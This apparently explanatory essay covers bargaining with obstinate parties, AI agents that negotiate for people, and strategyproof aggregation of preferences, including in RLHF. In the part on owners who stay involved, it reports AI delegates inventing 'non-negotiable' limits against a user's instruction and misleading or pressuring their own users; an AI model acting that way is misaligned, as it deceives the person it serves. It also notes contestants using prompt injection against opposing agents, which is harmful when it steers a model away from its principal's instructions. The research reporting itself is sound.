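So far, Ana has had no alternative to dealing with Ben. Now suppose that either of them can end the talks at any time, and that each would then earn $35 mowing lawns. Under the outside-option principle, the $35 shouldn't affect an even split, but it does affect how much Ben can gain by pretending to be stubborn.

If Ben insists on $70, Ana gets $30 by giving in and $35 by leaving, so she will never give in, however sure she is that he means it. The surer she is, the sooner she should leave. A flexible Ben can't get $70 by pretending to be obstinate, so he has no reason to pretend, and anyone who still demands $70 must be obstinate. Compte and Jehiel (2002), in *On the Role of Outside Options in Bargaining with Obstinate Parties*, proved that when leaving is better than accepting the obstinate demand, there is a single equilibrium, in which each flexible party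 reveals as soon as possible that it is flexible. They reached a similar conclusion when only one party has an outside option, and when the option may become available only later.

In this example, a $35 outside option makes it pointless for the other party to pose as someone who wants more than $65. Posing as someone who wants $60 can still work, because accepting the remaining $40 is better than leaving with $35. Outside options also don't rescue a deal with someone who really is obstinate. Ana leaves, and the two of them earn $70 in total when they could have shared $100. Anything else that gives a party a decent result without the other's consent, such as a right to call in an arbitrator, can have the same effect as an outside option.

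*Outside Options, Reputations, and the Partial Success of the Coase Conjecture* (2026) models a sale in which only the buyer knows how much they value the good and what else they could do. Either side may be committed to a fixed price. When many such prices are possible and commitment is very rare, the seller names a price below a certain limit, and the buyer immediately accepts or leaves. The limit is the larger of the lowest outside option a buyer might have and half the lowest value a buyer might place on the good. Haggling disappears here too, but some buyers still walk away. Wolitzky cites a 2013 model by Atakan and Ekmekci in which the outside option is to look for another bargaining partner, and this makes the outcome inefficient even when obstinate people are extremely rare.

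### When obstinate people choose their demands

Abreu and Gul's obstinate types don't choose their demands, but a politician who can't retreat from a public position usually chose it, and may have known then that retreat would be impossible. *Optimally Stubborn* (Sanktjohanser, 2025) gives the example of Theresa May, the British prime minister who announced "red lines" for the negotiations over leaving the European Union. Her government probably knew better than its counterparts how much it would suffer at home for crossing them.

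In Sanktjohanser's model, obstinate people choose their opening demand but can never accept less afterwards. Both sides announce their demands at the same time, and if the demands conflict, a war of attrition follows as before. Letting obstinate people choose their demand removes most of the model's predictive power. When obstinate people are rare, two equally patient people dividing $100 may each expect anything from nothing to $50, even in equilibria that treat them alike. Without that restriction, any division is possible.

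In one of Sanktjohanser's examples, a tenth of people are obstinate and everyone asks for either about $33 or $80. Flexible people choose $80 about 62 per cent of the time, and obstinate people about 77 per cent. If both ask for $33, they agree and get $50 each on average. If only one asks for $80, that person gives way immediately about 72 per cent of the time. If both ask for $80, they have a long fight. Flexible people expect to get about $37 and obstinate people about $36, so everyone would be better off if they all asked for $50.

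Nobody asks for $50 on their own, because people expect to hear $33 or $80 and assume that anyone who asks for something else is flexible. If Ana asked for $50 and Ben had asked for $80, he would never give way, and she would end up with $20. Her average payoff from asking for $50 would be about $34. Other pairs of demands can be worse. With $5 and $96, each person's average payoff is only about $6 when obstinate people are very rare.

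Obstinate people can also be the ones who ask for less. In another example, half the population is obstinate and asks for $33, while the flexible half asks for $80. An obstinate person who asked for $80 might get stuck against another $80 demand, but a flexible person can always back down. When someone asking for $80 meets someone asking for $33, the one asking for $80 gives way at once. Long fights happen only between two flexible people, so a long delay is evidence of flexibility, whereas in Abreu and Gul's model it is evidence of obstinacy.

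These results depend heavily on what people believe when they hear an unexpected demand. Sanktjohanser points out that if people always had to see some chance that such a demand came from an obstinate person, everyone would ask for $50 in any symmetric equilibrium where both kinds of people make the same demands. Adding a few people who always insist on exactly half has a similar effect when obstinate people of all types are very rare. Such people are easy to imagine, and most subjects in Chlaß and Miettinen's experiment committed themselves to half or slightly more. But if obstinate people are fairly common, several outcomes remain possible even when some people always insist on half.

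It also matters when people learn that they can't back down. In a 1994 model by Kambe, people choose a demand first and only then may discover that they can't retreat from it, and the sharp prediction still holds. So predicting how a negotiation will go requires knowing both how many people are obstinate and whether they knew, when they chose their demands, that they would be stuck with them.

### Computer players that wanted 70 per cent

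In real disputes, researchers can rarely tell who is obstinate and who is posing. In a laboratory, they can add computer players that never give in, and they can tell all the subjects about these players. In *Bargaining and reputation*, Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015) used this method to test Abreu and Gul's model. Each subject in a pair made one demand. If the two demands were incompatible, both then decided repeatedly whether to insist or give in.

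As the theory predicts, people posed as stubborn by copying the computer players' demands. But they underestimated the losses this would bring, making aggressive demands too often and holding out for longer than they should have before agreeing. Some instead opened by claiming only a third, which Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer attribute to a wish to avoid conflict.

Heggedal, Helland and Knutsen (2022), in *The Power of Outside Options in the Presence of Obstinate Types*, tested whether outside options remove this temptation. In their experiment, 392 students in Norway and Denmark played 2,180 games. Partners took turns proposing how to divide a sum, which shrank by 10 per cent after each round. In some sessions, each student had a one in four chance of meeting a computer player that always demanded 70 per cent. In some sessions, either partner could also end the talks, which gave each of them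 a third of what was left. That was slightly more than the 30 per cent the computer players offered, so students should have stopped copying them.

Most of them did. The results below leave out the first three games, when people were still learning. The opening demands are the ones students made against any opponent, and the delays are from games between two students.

| Sessions with computer players | No outside option | Outside option |
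|---|---|---|
| Opening demands of exactly 70 per cent | 45% | 13% |
| Average delay | 1.6 rounds | 0.3 rounds |

When two students with an outside option met, they agreed immediately in 63 per cent of games, and the average demand that partners accepted without delay was 53 per cent, as the theory predicts for two flexible people.

Yet the students were not clearly better off. With the outside option, they lost about 11 per cent of the money, which was within two percentage points of the loss without it. They lost less to delay but left too often, and each time gave up at least a third of the total. Many left when accepting would have paid them more. Demands that drove a partner to leave immediately averaged 65 per cent, which still offered that partner slightly more than a third. Heggedal and colleagues think most of these people were rejecting unfairness. A moderately greedy demand is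 therefore riskier than in Compte and Jehiel's model, where people leave only if it pays.

The second surprise, from the sessions without computer players, was that the outside option made no difference to posing. About 11 per cent of opening demands were above two thirds without the option and 10 per cent with it, though the option did reduce the average delay by about 0.6 rounds. Some students seemed naturally obstinate. Heggedal and colleagues put their share at 10 to 13 per cent, and the other students didn't copy them. Very high demands stayed about as common in later games, even though partners routinely rejected them. Dilip Abreu and Rajiv Sethi had shown in 2003 that obstinate people need not die out in an evolving population if flexibility is even slightly disadvantageous.

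Heggedal and colleagues suggest that people copy obstinacy only if they share an idea of what it looks like. The computer players gave everyone the same idea, which was to demand 70 per cent. Another possibility is that students felt freer to be greedy because they could pass for computers. To test this, the experimenters ran further sessions in which students learned after each game whether they had faced a person or a computer. The share of 70 per cent demands changed by less than one percentage point. In other sessions, without computer players, students could demand only 50 or 70 per cent, which left just one way to be greedy. Demands for 70 per cent rose by 15 points, though the statistical evidence was mixed. The experimenters never asked students what they believed about each other, so the explanation based on a shared idea is plausible but untested.

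Outside the laboratory, bargaining looks less like a war of attrition. According to Wolitzky, studies of union contracts find that strikes become more common and last longer when the two sides know less about each other, which fits the general idea. But Abreu and Gul's model also requires one side to give in completely, and a person who proposes a compromise has already lost. In practice, one side seldom gives in completely. Compromises are more common, and people who propose them often get them. Data on haggling over eBay listings also contain many offers to split the difference, as well as more talks that fail for good than the theory predicts.

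## AI agents that negotiate for one side

The computer players in those experiments were programmed to hold out for 70 per cent and could do nothing else. Anyone who lets software negotiate for them can try the same tactic. Ana could tell an AI assistant to refuse any share of the $100 below $70, and then switch off her phone. If Ben believes that the assistant will obey and that he can't reach Ana, he does best to take the $30.

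Such delegates might therefore make intransigence easy and common. But a delegate can have an advantage because it is more capable than its opponent, uses a harsher tone, opens with a higher demand, or is truly committed, so that nothing the other side does can move it. These reasons are easy to confuse. Schelling's argument is about true commitment, but experiments on AI delegates have mostly measured capability, tone and opening demands.

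### Why delegates might be harder to move

Human negotiators get tired, and many soften when the other side is upset. Vaccaro and Curhan (2026), in *Personality Engineering with AI Agents*, argue that AI agents can stay dominant despite emotional appeals and begin each negotiation unaffected by the last. They propose experiments but don't report any. Still, the claim is clearly true of very simple programs, such as one that only compares each offer with $70 and so treats the thousandth offer like the first.

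Ana can also let Ben read the program. He would have to take a human negotiator's word that her orders were strict, but he can check a few lines of code himself. Code that both sides can read and neither can change comes close to the simple, universal means of commitment that Schelling thought bargainers lacked.

A company's delegate may also handle thousands of deals under a single policy. In 2022, Walmart began using an automated system to renegotiate supplier contracts that people couldn't have handled one by one, according to *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025). Suppose a shop's delegate can save a sale worth $50 in profit by giving a $20 discount. If this were the only sale, the delegate should agree. But if the customer tells 100 others, who would have paid the full price and now insist on the same discount, the concession costs another $2,000. Schelling's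 union, which deals with many employers, has the same reason to stand firm.

A long record of refusals also makes stubbornness more believable. In Abreu and Gul's model, if Ana demands $60, Ben demands $80 and each has a 1 per cent chance of being obstinate, Ben usually gives way at once. Suppose other people's experiences with Ben's delegate raise his chance of being obstinate to 50 per cent. He would then need only 14 weeks of holding out to convince Ana that he is obstinate, while she would need 46 weeks to convince him that she is. As a result, Ana gives way at the start 96 per cent of the time.

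Even a delegate with no fixed minimum may gain from being inflexible. *Bargaining with Absentmindedness* (Wittbrodt, 2026) studies a bargainer that can't adjust its answers to the stage of the talks. This could be a forgetful person, or a committee whose mandate lists the deals it may accept but doesn't mention the deadline. An AI delegate with standing instructions could be in the same position.

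Suppose Ben makes all the offers, there are two rounds, and waiting costs nothing. Only two deals are possible, $70 for Ben and $30 for Ana, or the reverse. A negotiator who knows that the last round has come will accept $30 for Ana, so Ben never needs to offer her more. Now suppose Ana's delegate has to treat a $30 offer the same way in both rounds. There are three equilibria:

| Delegate's response to $30 | Ben's offers to Ana | Expected payoffs (Ana / Ben) | Chance of no deal |
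|---|---|---|---|
| Always accepts | $30 | $30 / $70 | 0% |
| Accepts 3 times in 7 | $30, then $30 or $70 | $35 / $47 | 18% |
| Always refuses | $70 | $70 / $30 | 0% |

Ana can't lose by being inflexible here, but she may not gain either, and in the middle row she gains $5 while Ben loses $23. The delegate's refusals are reasonable because it can't tell whether an offer is the first or the last. In the third equilibrium, it would assume that any $30 offer came in the first round and that a better one would follow.

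However, Wittbrodt finds that the delegate loses this advantage if Ben can offer any division of the money, waiting has even a small cost, and Ben's offers don't depend on what happened earlier. Ben then offers nothing in either round, and the delegate accepts at once. A delegate that expects some amount later will take slightly less now, so Ben can reduce any concession to nothing. To protect Ana when haggling over a price, the delegate needs a minimum it won't go below, and Ben has to know about it.

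### Racing to commit first

In the earlier example, Ana and Ben can each commit to demanding $70. Whoever commits first gets $70 and the other gets $30, so being first is worth $40. Each has a reason to spend money on faster software or a better connection.

Suppose whoever spends more commits first, and neither person gets the money back. No fixed amount is safe, because the other person could spend a dollar more. In equilibrium, each spends a random amount between nothing and $40, or $20 on average. Each has an even chance of getting $70 or $30, so after subtracting what they spend, each expects $30, no more than the loser would have got without a spending race.

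Another way to win is to commit earlier, perhaps before the talks begin or before Ana knows who Ben is. But earlier commitments rest on less information. If Ana tells her delegate on Monday never to sell her bicycle for less than $200, and nobody can change the instruction, the delegate will turn away a $150 offer on Friday, even if she has since learned the frame is cracked. Two delegates may also commit within a fraction of a second of each other. Like Schelling's correspondents whose letters cross, neither hears from the other in time, and they deadlock.

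Letting the delegates read each other's code before they start can make matters worse. Suppose Ben writes a cautious program that reads its opponent's code and accepts $30 if the opponent will always insist on $70. Ana's best reply is a program that reads nothing and always insists on $70. If Ben expects this, he may also send a program that reads nothing, and then neither of them gets any money. Being able to read the other side's code is a weakness here, for the same reason that Schelling's bargainer may prefer to be unreachable.

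People who study AI bargaining call this a commitment race. As in the earlier model of commitments that sometimes fail, making commitments more reliable doesn't prevent deadlock unless both sides know who will commit. A race to make threats could do more damage. Surrogate goals, described in a later section, are meant to limit that damage.

### Why delegates might give way

Most of today's delegates are language models, not programs of a few lines. Companies train these models to be helpful and pleasant, and the models have a well-known tendency to agree with whoever is talking to them, which in a negotiation may include the other side.

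Developers can also decide how hard their agents should bargain. Loupia (2026), in *Les agents IA négocient à votre place*, reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is consulting law firms before it deploys its own negotiating agents, to learn how lawyers defend a client without crushing the other side. A developer that chose restraint could make millions of agents more moderate at once, though it might lose customers to a rival that didn't.

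Ana's instructions to her AI agent may not bind her at all if she can change them in secret. Suppose she shows Ben an instruction to refuse anything under $70, and he offers $50 and waits. She would rather have $50 than nothing, so she rewrites the instruction. If Ben expects this, he has no reason to offer $70. Reading the agent's code won't convince him that it will hold out for $70 unless he also knows that this is the code he is bargaining with and that Ana can't replace it before time runs out.

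A third party could hold the instructions until the talks end, but Ben might pay that third party to release them, as the seller could in Schelling's bet on the house. How strong the commitment is therefore depends more on the arrangements around the delegate than on the delegate. A company with one policy for thousands of customers has a similar problem, because it can make exceptions as long as the other customers don't find out.

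Software also makes it easier to test a bargainer in advance. If Ana's delegate runs on a public model and Ben can guess its instructions, he can try a thousand offers on his own copy before the real talks begin. A human negotiator would notice and become suspicious, but each new copy starts with no memory of the earlier attempts. If the delegate is bluffing about $70 and will settle for $30, Ben finds out and offers $30. But if it refuses everything below $70, his tests convince him of that, which is what Ana wants.

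Wittbrodt's model doesn't include this kind of testing, which would teach Ben nothing there because in equilibrium he already knows how the delegate behaves. But the model does give an idea of what happens if he can keep asking by opening new conversations with the delegate. A delegate that accepts $30 three times in seven has only a 0.4 per cent chance of refusing it ten times in a row. With ten rounds instead of two, Ana's expected gain over $30 in that equilibrium falls from about $5 to less than 30 cents. Repeated asking doesn't work on a delegate that always refuses $30.

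### What a stronger model is worth

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the company's employees let AI agents buy and sell their belongings. Claude first interviewed each person, usually for less than ten minutes, about what they wanted to trade, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents then posted items, haggled and closed deals in a chat channel without consulting anyone. Anthropic ran the market four times with the same people. The employees exchanged the goods for only one of these runs, in which the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

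In two of the runs, including the real one, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's leading model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. Because the models were assigned at random, the comparison is good evidence about capability. People with Opus completed about two more deals on average. Opus sellers got $2.68 more than Haiku sellers for the same item, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers. The median price was $12. These estimates cover only completed sales, so they may overstate the price differences if Opus agents were also better at finding good opportunities.

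Opus, the stronger model, asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby, and several interested buyers bid it up to $65. Haiku asked $40 for the same ruby and let a buyer talk it down to $35. Opus did better partly by choosing a better opening price and making use of competition, not necessarily by refusing to make concessions.

The people with weaker agents hardly noticed the disadvantage. On a seven-point scale, where 4 meant fair to both sides, deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents averaged 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the results of their Opus run and 11 preferred their Haiku run, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People may therefore never find out that a weaker agent lost them money, though they usually know when they lose money to a stubborn opponent.

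### Tone, and the talks that fail

Some employees wanted a friendly agent because they would be trading with colleagues. Others told theirs to negotiate hard and start with low offers. Items from the aggressive sellers sold for about $6 more, but these sellers had also asked for about $26 more in their interviews. After accounting for asking prices, Anthropic found a difference of about $1, which was not statistically significant. Aggressive sellers were not significantly more likely to sell, and aggressive buyers did not pay significantly less.

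This is weaker evidence than the comparison between models, because participants chose both their instructions and their asking prices. People who asked for an aggressive agent may have owned different things or cared less about selling. A high asking price is also one of the main ways to be tough, so adjusting for it leaves only the effect of the agent's manner. The estimates are also imprecise: going by the reported p-value, the result for aggressive buyers is compatible with anything from paying about $3 less to paying about $4 more.

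A follow-up, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), dealt with the problem of people choosing their own instructions. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, and their agents traded the books. Anthropic then re-ran each market dozens of times, using models and instructions that it varied itself. The model again affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did.

But instructions can matter when everyone uses the same model. Vaccaro and colleagues ran a competition in which 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote prompts for negotiating agents, all of which ran on OpenAI's small model GPT-4o-mini. The agents negotiated with one another about 120,000 times, over the price of a chair, the terms of a lease or a job offer. A separate language model rated how strongly each prompt emphasised warmth, meaning being friendly and showing an understanding of the other side's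 needs. The researchers also rated dominance.

Warm agents reached agreement more often, whether the talks covered only price or several issues that could be traded off. In the talks with several issues, they also earned more points overall. But when talks ended in a deal, warm agents claimed less for themselves and dominant agents claimed more. A warm manner therefore helped mainly by preventing deadlock.

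Whether a tough delegate does better can depend on how we count failed talks. Suppose a warm delegate closes 90 per cent of its talks and gets $48 per deal, while a dominant one closes 75 per cent and gets $56. The dominant delegate is $8 ahead on completed deals. But if failed talks are worth nothing, the warm delegate averages $43.20 per negotiation and the dominant one $42. The dominant delegate would have to close just over 77 per cent of its talks to catch up. Counting only completed deals also overstates the dominant delegate's performance, because it is more likely to reach a deal with opponents who give way easily.

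The fallback also matters. If each failed negotiation leaves the owner with $20, perhaps because another buyer is waiting, the warm delegate averages $45.20 and the dominant one $47. Toughness is therefore a better policy for a shop with other customers waiting than for someone selling their only car before moving abroad. These averages leave out the other side's losses. If the other side's fallback is zero, it loses the whole value of the deal in every deadlock.

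The competition doesn't prove that adding a few warm phrases to a prompt would produce the same results. Contestants wrote their own prompts, and those who emphasised warmth may have given their agents better advice in other ways. The winning entry combined traditional negotiation preparation with techniques specific to AI. Some contestants also used prompt injection (text written to make the opposing model follow the wrong instructions), which has nothing to do with a negotiator's manner.

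An agent called HardHeaded won the 2011 Automated Negotiating Agents Competition, in which conventional programs bargained against a deadline. It conceded little until time had nearly run out, which works well against opponents that concede earlier but is riskier against copies of itself. The organisers later found that the winning strategies were not necessarily the ones that held up best against different opponents. In a later league, agents negotiated repeatedly with people, and the most successful one exchanged favours from one negotiation to the next.

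### When the owner stays involved

People may stay in contact with the AI agents that negotiate for them. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu et al., 2026) compared agents that had only a written description of a user's preferences with agents that could also talk to the user. Another language model played the user. It discussed the preferences at the start, answered questions and had to approve any deal. The preferences and the rules of the game were the same with and without this contact. The experiment covered seven games, eight models and 11,200 negotiations, and talks that ended without a deal had a payoff of zero.

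With a user present, the delegates earned 13.7 per cent more on average. They made more extreme opening offers in some games and conceded in smaller steps in most, making about five offers per negotiation instead of three. The gains came mainly from games about a price or a sum of money. Having a user made no significant difference in the two games where the sides divided several kinds of goods and could both gain by trading what they valued less for what they valued more.

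Delegates gained nothing from a user who only ever replied "I'll leave it to you", and got about half the full gain from one who took part in the opening conversation and then went quiet. So the delegates did better because of what users told them, and having somebody to report to was not enough.

The delegates also presented flexible preferences as fixed limits, in about 3 per cent of negotiations without a user and about 17 per cent of those with one. One user described a figure as a target, not a minimum, and told the delegate not to invent a stricter limit. The delegate then told the other side that the figure was "non-negotiable".

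Within each model, the correlation between claiming false limits and payoffs was typically only 0.08, compared with 0.39 for more extreme opening offers and 0.18 for smaller concessions. These correlations don't prove that a higher opening demand caused a better result. But the weak correlation for false limits fits Schelling's view that a commitment has to be believable, since the opposing delegate had no way to tell whether a limit was real.

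Delegates sometimes also put pressure on their own users. In one negotiation, a delegate urged its user to accept a price, claiming that the seller would not go lower, although the seller had never said so. Pan and colleagues found misleading or otherwise improper behaviour towards the user in 14 per cent of the negotiations that included a user. A person who hears about the talks only from a delegate may therefore give in to a counterpart who was willing to compromise.

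*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when people give up control altogether. Its 243 participants played in groups of three, trading coloured chips that were worth different amounts to each player. Everyone played three games, each with a different kind of optional help from the same language model. An adviser suggested moves, which the player could change. A coach commented on the player's own plan. A delegate made the move itself, and the player couldn't veto it.

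When asked what they would choose for another game, 44 per cent of players picked the adviser, which left them in control, and only 19 per cent picked the delegate. Yet only the groups with access to delegates seemed to do better than earlier groups with no AI. They achieved about 8 percentage points more of the greatest possible total gain, but this difference was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

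The likely reason for any difference is that people made the model's proposals more cautious. When players with an adviser changed its suggestion, they reduced the size of the trade more often than they increased it. Left to themselves, people tended towards small, even swaps, such as one chip for one chip. (They were also short of time. The model took about ten seconds of each 60-second turn to reply, which left less time to consider its advice.)

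The delegates showed no sign of taking advantage of people who played for themselves. In the delegate games, players who made all their own proposals did slightly better on average than those who used the delegate, but the comparison is rough because players chose whether to use it. The game rewarded players for finding trades that both sides wanted, which leaves less room for intransigence than haggling over one price.

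The habit of proposing even swaps cost these players money, but a similar habit can prevent deadlock when there is only a fixed sum to divide, as in Chlaß and Miettinen's experiment. Handing the decision to software could remove this protection against deadlock, unless the software has learned the same habit.

### Real limits and pretended ones

In Schelling's example, a house buyer gains by convincing the seller that the buyer's limit is well below the real one. An AI agent that reveals its owner's real limit gives up this advantage.

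Many AI delegates reveal their owner's limit to the other side. Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, tested 17 openly available models on tasks such as seeking refunds, disputing bills and selling second-hand goods. The other side was a program with fixed rules for making concessions. Delegates revealed the limit in 2 to 80 per cent of negotiations, depending on the model. Nearly all the models stayed within the limit more reliably than they kept it secret. One asked an internet company for a $165 credit, said it would accept $145 or more, and got $145.

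Liu measured how much revealing the owner's limit worsens the result, on a scale where 0 is a deal exactly at that limit and 1 is the best result a faithful delegate could get. A carefully designed program without a language model averaged 0.70, but its average fell to zero when Liu added one sentence that revealed the limit. The same kind of sentence lowered the results of two language models by about 0.3 in negotiations that ended in a deal with or without it and where the delegate hadn't already revealed the limit itself. These figures are close to the worst case, because Liu designed the opposing program to offer exactly the limit as soon as it learned it. Opponents based on language models often fail to use such information.

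A program that never conceded did badly in the same test, driving the other side away in 97 per cent of negotiations and averaging 0.02. But Liu had also programmed the other side to leave after two successive demands far beyond anything it could accept, provided at least five turns had passed. A human opponent might have left sooner or given way. The careful program did well partly because it gave useful evidence, such as a receipt, and took its case to a higher level when a company claimed to have made its final offer.

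Liu also tested the delegates against stubborn opponents. A negotiation counted as a success if the delegate reached the right outcome without breaking its owner's limit, exceeding its authority or revealing a secret. The success rate was 7 percentage points lower against an opponent that opened with a very poor offer and conceded slowly than against a cooperative one, and 9 points lower against one that stonewalled. In other versions, the opponent made the same concessions as the cooperative one but invented a deadline, or a law or policy that capped its offer. Neither claim had a clear effect. Pretended limits also achieved little in the test by Pan and colleagues.

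The table shows how these experiments dealt with the four possible sources of advantage. It leaves out Zhu and colleagues because they varied only how much control people kept.

| Study | Capability | Tone | Opening demand | True commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (*Project Deal*) | Random choice of two models | Participants' choice | Participants' choice | Not tested |
| Vaccaro and colleagues | Same model for everyone | Ratings of contestants' prompts | Not separated from tone | Not tested |
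| Pan and colleagues | Same model on both sides | Not tested | Measured in each negotiation | False limits only |
| Liu | 17 models against one program | Opponent's wording varied | Opponent's offers varied | A program that never conceded |

No delegate in these experiments had a demand that the other side could check and nobody could change. Even Liu's stubborn program could not prove to its opponent that it would never change its position. The closest evidence is the experiment by Heggedal and colleagues, in which many students without an outside option copied the computer players' fixed demand. If stubborn delegates became common, people who had never planned to be stubborn might give their own delegates the same instructions.

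## AI systems that combine many people's preferences

When an aggregator computes the result from everyone's reported preferences, participants have no opponent to threaten or outlast, so the easiest way to be intransigent is to misreport their preferences. How much they gain by misreporting depends on the formula the aggregator uses.

### Averages and medians

Suppose five colleagues share an AI assistant and must choose how formal it should sound, on a scale from 0 to 100. They want 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70. If the assistant uses the mean of their answers, the setting is 50. The person who wants 70 can answer 100 instead, which raises the mean to 56. The median, which is the middle answer, stays at 50.

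The others can exaggerate too. If the system averages the reports, the two people who want less than 50 do best to report 0, and the two who want more than 50 do best to report 100.

| Reports | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 30, 40, 50, 60, 70 (all honest) | 50 | 50 |
| 30, 40, 50, 60, 100 (one exaggerates) | 56 | 50 |
| 0, 0, 50, 100, 100 (all but the middle person exaggerate) | 50 | 50 |
| 0, 0, 50, 100, 70 (the person who wants 70 returns to honesty) | 44 | 50 |

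When everyone exaggerates, the mean returns to 50, but anyone who goes back to telling the truth moves it further from what they want. The exaggerations don't always cancel out. Suppose the five want 80, 85, 90, 95 and 100, which gives an honest mean of 90. The person who wants 80 can report 0, and the mean will be only 80 even if the other four all report 100. Nobody can do better by changing only their own report, so the group ends up with the lowest setting that anyone wanted.

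Under the median, the person who wants 70 gains nothing by reporting 100, because 70 is already above the middle report. They could move the median only by reporting less than 50, which would lower it. The person who wants 50 already has it. The median is therefore strategyproof, meaning nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences, provided each person likes a setting less the further it moves from their ideal in either direction. Someone who was happy with a very formal or a very casual assistant but hated anything in between might still gain by lying.

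Hervé Moulin described all the rules of this kind in 1980. As Jia (2026) recounts in *Strategyproof Aggregation in Euclidean Spaces*, a rule on a single scale that uses only people's ideal points, treats everyone alike, and is Pareto efficient and strategyproof must be a median, possibly with fixed "phantom" reports added to the real ones. Taking the mean gives the same result as one of these rules once people exaggerate. With five people, the result is always the median of their true ideal points and four phantoms at 20, 40, 60 and 80. A designer who likes that result could compute the median directly, and people could then report honestly.

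Medians can also combine ranges. Miller (2026), in *The Limits of Tolerance*, suggests that a developer might ask evaluators which answers they find acceptable on a scale from politically left to right. Suppose three evaluators accept the ranges 1 to 6, 2 to 3 and 4 to 5. A majority accepts answers from 2 to 3 and from 4 to 5, but not the more central answers between 3 and 4. Taking the median of the lower limits and the median of the upper limits gives a single range, from 2 to 5. If each evaluator prefers a result with both limits closer to their own, this rule is strategyproof, while averaging the limits is not.

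### Ratings that train a model

Developers often train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters compare pairs of responses. The developer fits a formula that predicts their choices, then trains the chatbot to produce responses that the formula scores highly. When raters disagree, the developer has to combine their preferences.

Raters who only choose between two responses can still exaggerate their preferences, because the standard formula estimates how strongly someone prefers a response from how consistently they choose it. A rater who mildly prefers polite responses might pick the politer one 60 per cent of the time. If they picked it 99 per cent of the time instead, they would appear to care about 11 times as much.

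*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows how such a rater can benefit. Suppose one rater cares only about thoroughness and another only about friendliness. Response A scores 1/2 on both, while response B scores 3/4 for thoroughness and 0 for friendliness. If both raters are honest, A is worth 1 point in total and B is worth 3/4, so a method that maximises the total teaches the model to give A. Now suppose the first rater pretends to dislike friendliness as much as they like thoroughness. A then appears to be worth nothing to them, which lowers its total to 1/2, below B's 3/4, so the model learns to give B. The first rater gets 3/4 instead of 1/2, and the second gets nothing.

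Picking the response with the higher minimum value across raters doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the second rater gives half weight to each quality, so that A is worth 1/2 to both raters, while B is worth 3/4 to the first and 3/8 to the second. The method chooses A. If the first rater tells the same lie, A seems to be worth nothing to them, so the method switches to B, which they prefer.

A single liar can do much more damage in a larger group. Suppose ten raters each get 1 point from response A and nothing from B, while an eleventh gets nothing from A and 0.01 points from B. Response B also contains a numbered list, which nobody cares about. If the eleventh rater claims to love numbered lists so much that B appears to give them more than 10 points, the model learns to give B, and the true total falls from 10 points to 0.01. Exaggerating their real taste wouldn't have worked, because B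 contains so little of what they like. The attack works only if the scale lets one rater claim a preference stronger than the ten others' mild preferences combined.

Strategyproof methods have a different problem. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with k raters, any such method can give them only 1/k of the best possible total value, however much data it has. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a 1970s result about voting. If people can rank the options in any order, a strategyproof rule that can select three or more of them must always follow the same person's ranking. That person's favourite response might be worth 1 point to them and almost nothing to nine others, even though another response would be worth just under 1 point to all ten.

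To escape this result, Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the model can adjust each quality of its responses independently. Their method estimates how much weight each rater gives each quality, with a margin of error. It then takes the median weight for each quality and chooses the behaviour that does best under the least favourable medians within those margins. If the median rater likes friendliness, the model should be as friendly as it can be. Someone who already likes friendliness gains nothing by claiming to love it, for the same reason that reporting 100 didn't help the colleague who wanted 70.

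With perfect information about the weights people report, the method would be exactly strategyproof, but estimation errors can let raters gain something by lying. The upper limit on this gain is proportional to √(d/n), ignoring minor terms, where d is the number of qualities and n is the number of comparisons each rater makes. Quadrupling the number of comparisons halves the limit. The comparisons also have to cover the whole range of possible behaviour, because a rater might lie to push the model towards any part of it.

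The method loses accuracy in two ways. Using medians instead of averages causes a loss of up to about √(d/k), which shrinks as raters are added. Estimation error causes a further loss of up to about k√(d/n), which grows with the number of raters. With four times as many raters, each would have to make 16 times as many comparisons to keep this loss from growing.

These bounds also rely on the median taste approaching the average taste as the group grows, which needn't happen if tastes are lopsided. Suppose jokes in a response are worth −1 point each to 60 raters and +4 to another 40. Including them would add 100 points in total, but the method leaves them out because the median rater dislikes them. Adding more raters with the same mix of tastes wouldn't change this. A method that included the jokes would probably also reward exaggeration, since 40 people who love jokes give the same answers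 as 40 who pretend to.

The assumption that the model can adjust each quality independently is also hard to satisfy. It fails in the example of responses A and B, where the model has to be less thorough to be friendlier.

### Several questions at once

Taking a separate median for each question is strategyproof if people care only about the straight-line distance between the result and their ideal. But it can produce a result that everyone likes less than some alternative. Suppose three residents helping to set a town's budget each want to spend an extra $1 million on a different service (parks, buses or libraries) and nothing extra on the other two. The median for every service is zero. All three would prefer to spend an extra third of a million on each service, because that result is 0.82 from each resident's ideal, while the median result is 1 away.

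Jia proves that, for three or more people and any number of questions, the question-by-question median has the best worst-case performance of any strategyproof rule that uses no lotteries and ignores who submitted which report. Under the median, the total distance from people's ideals is never more than about 1.55 times the minimum, and in the budget example it is 1.22 times.

Treating people unequally can help a small group. With four people and at least three questions, counting one person's report twice reduces the worst case from at least 1.49 to 1.41. Jia shows that any such advantage disappears as the group grows.

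Medians also give power to whoever writes the questions. Suppose three residents want to spend these amounts, in millions of dollars:

| Resident | Parks | Buses | Total | Parks minus buses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | 4 | 4 | −4 |
| Median | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

If the aggregator uses separate questions about park and bus spending, the town spends nothing on either. If it uses questions about the total and the difference between the two, the town spends $2 million on each. Both procedures are strategyproof, meaning no resident can gain by lying, but an official who wants more spending can get it by choosing the second set of questions.

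### Dividing resources by Nash welfare

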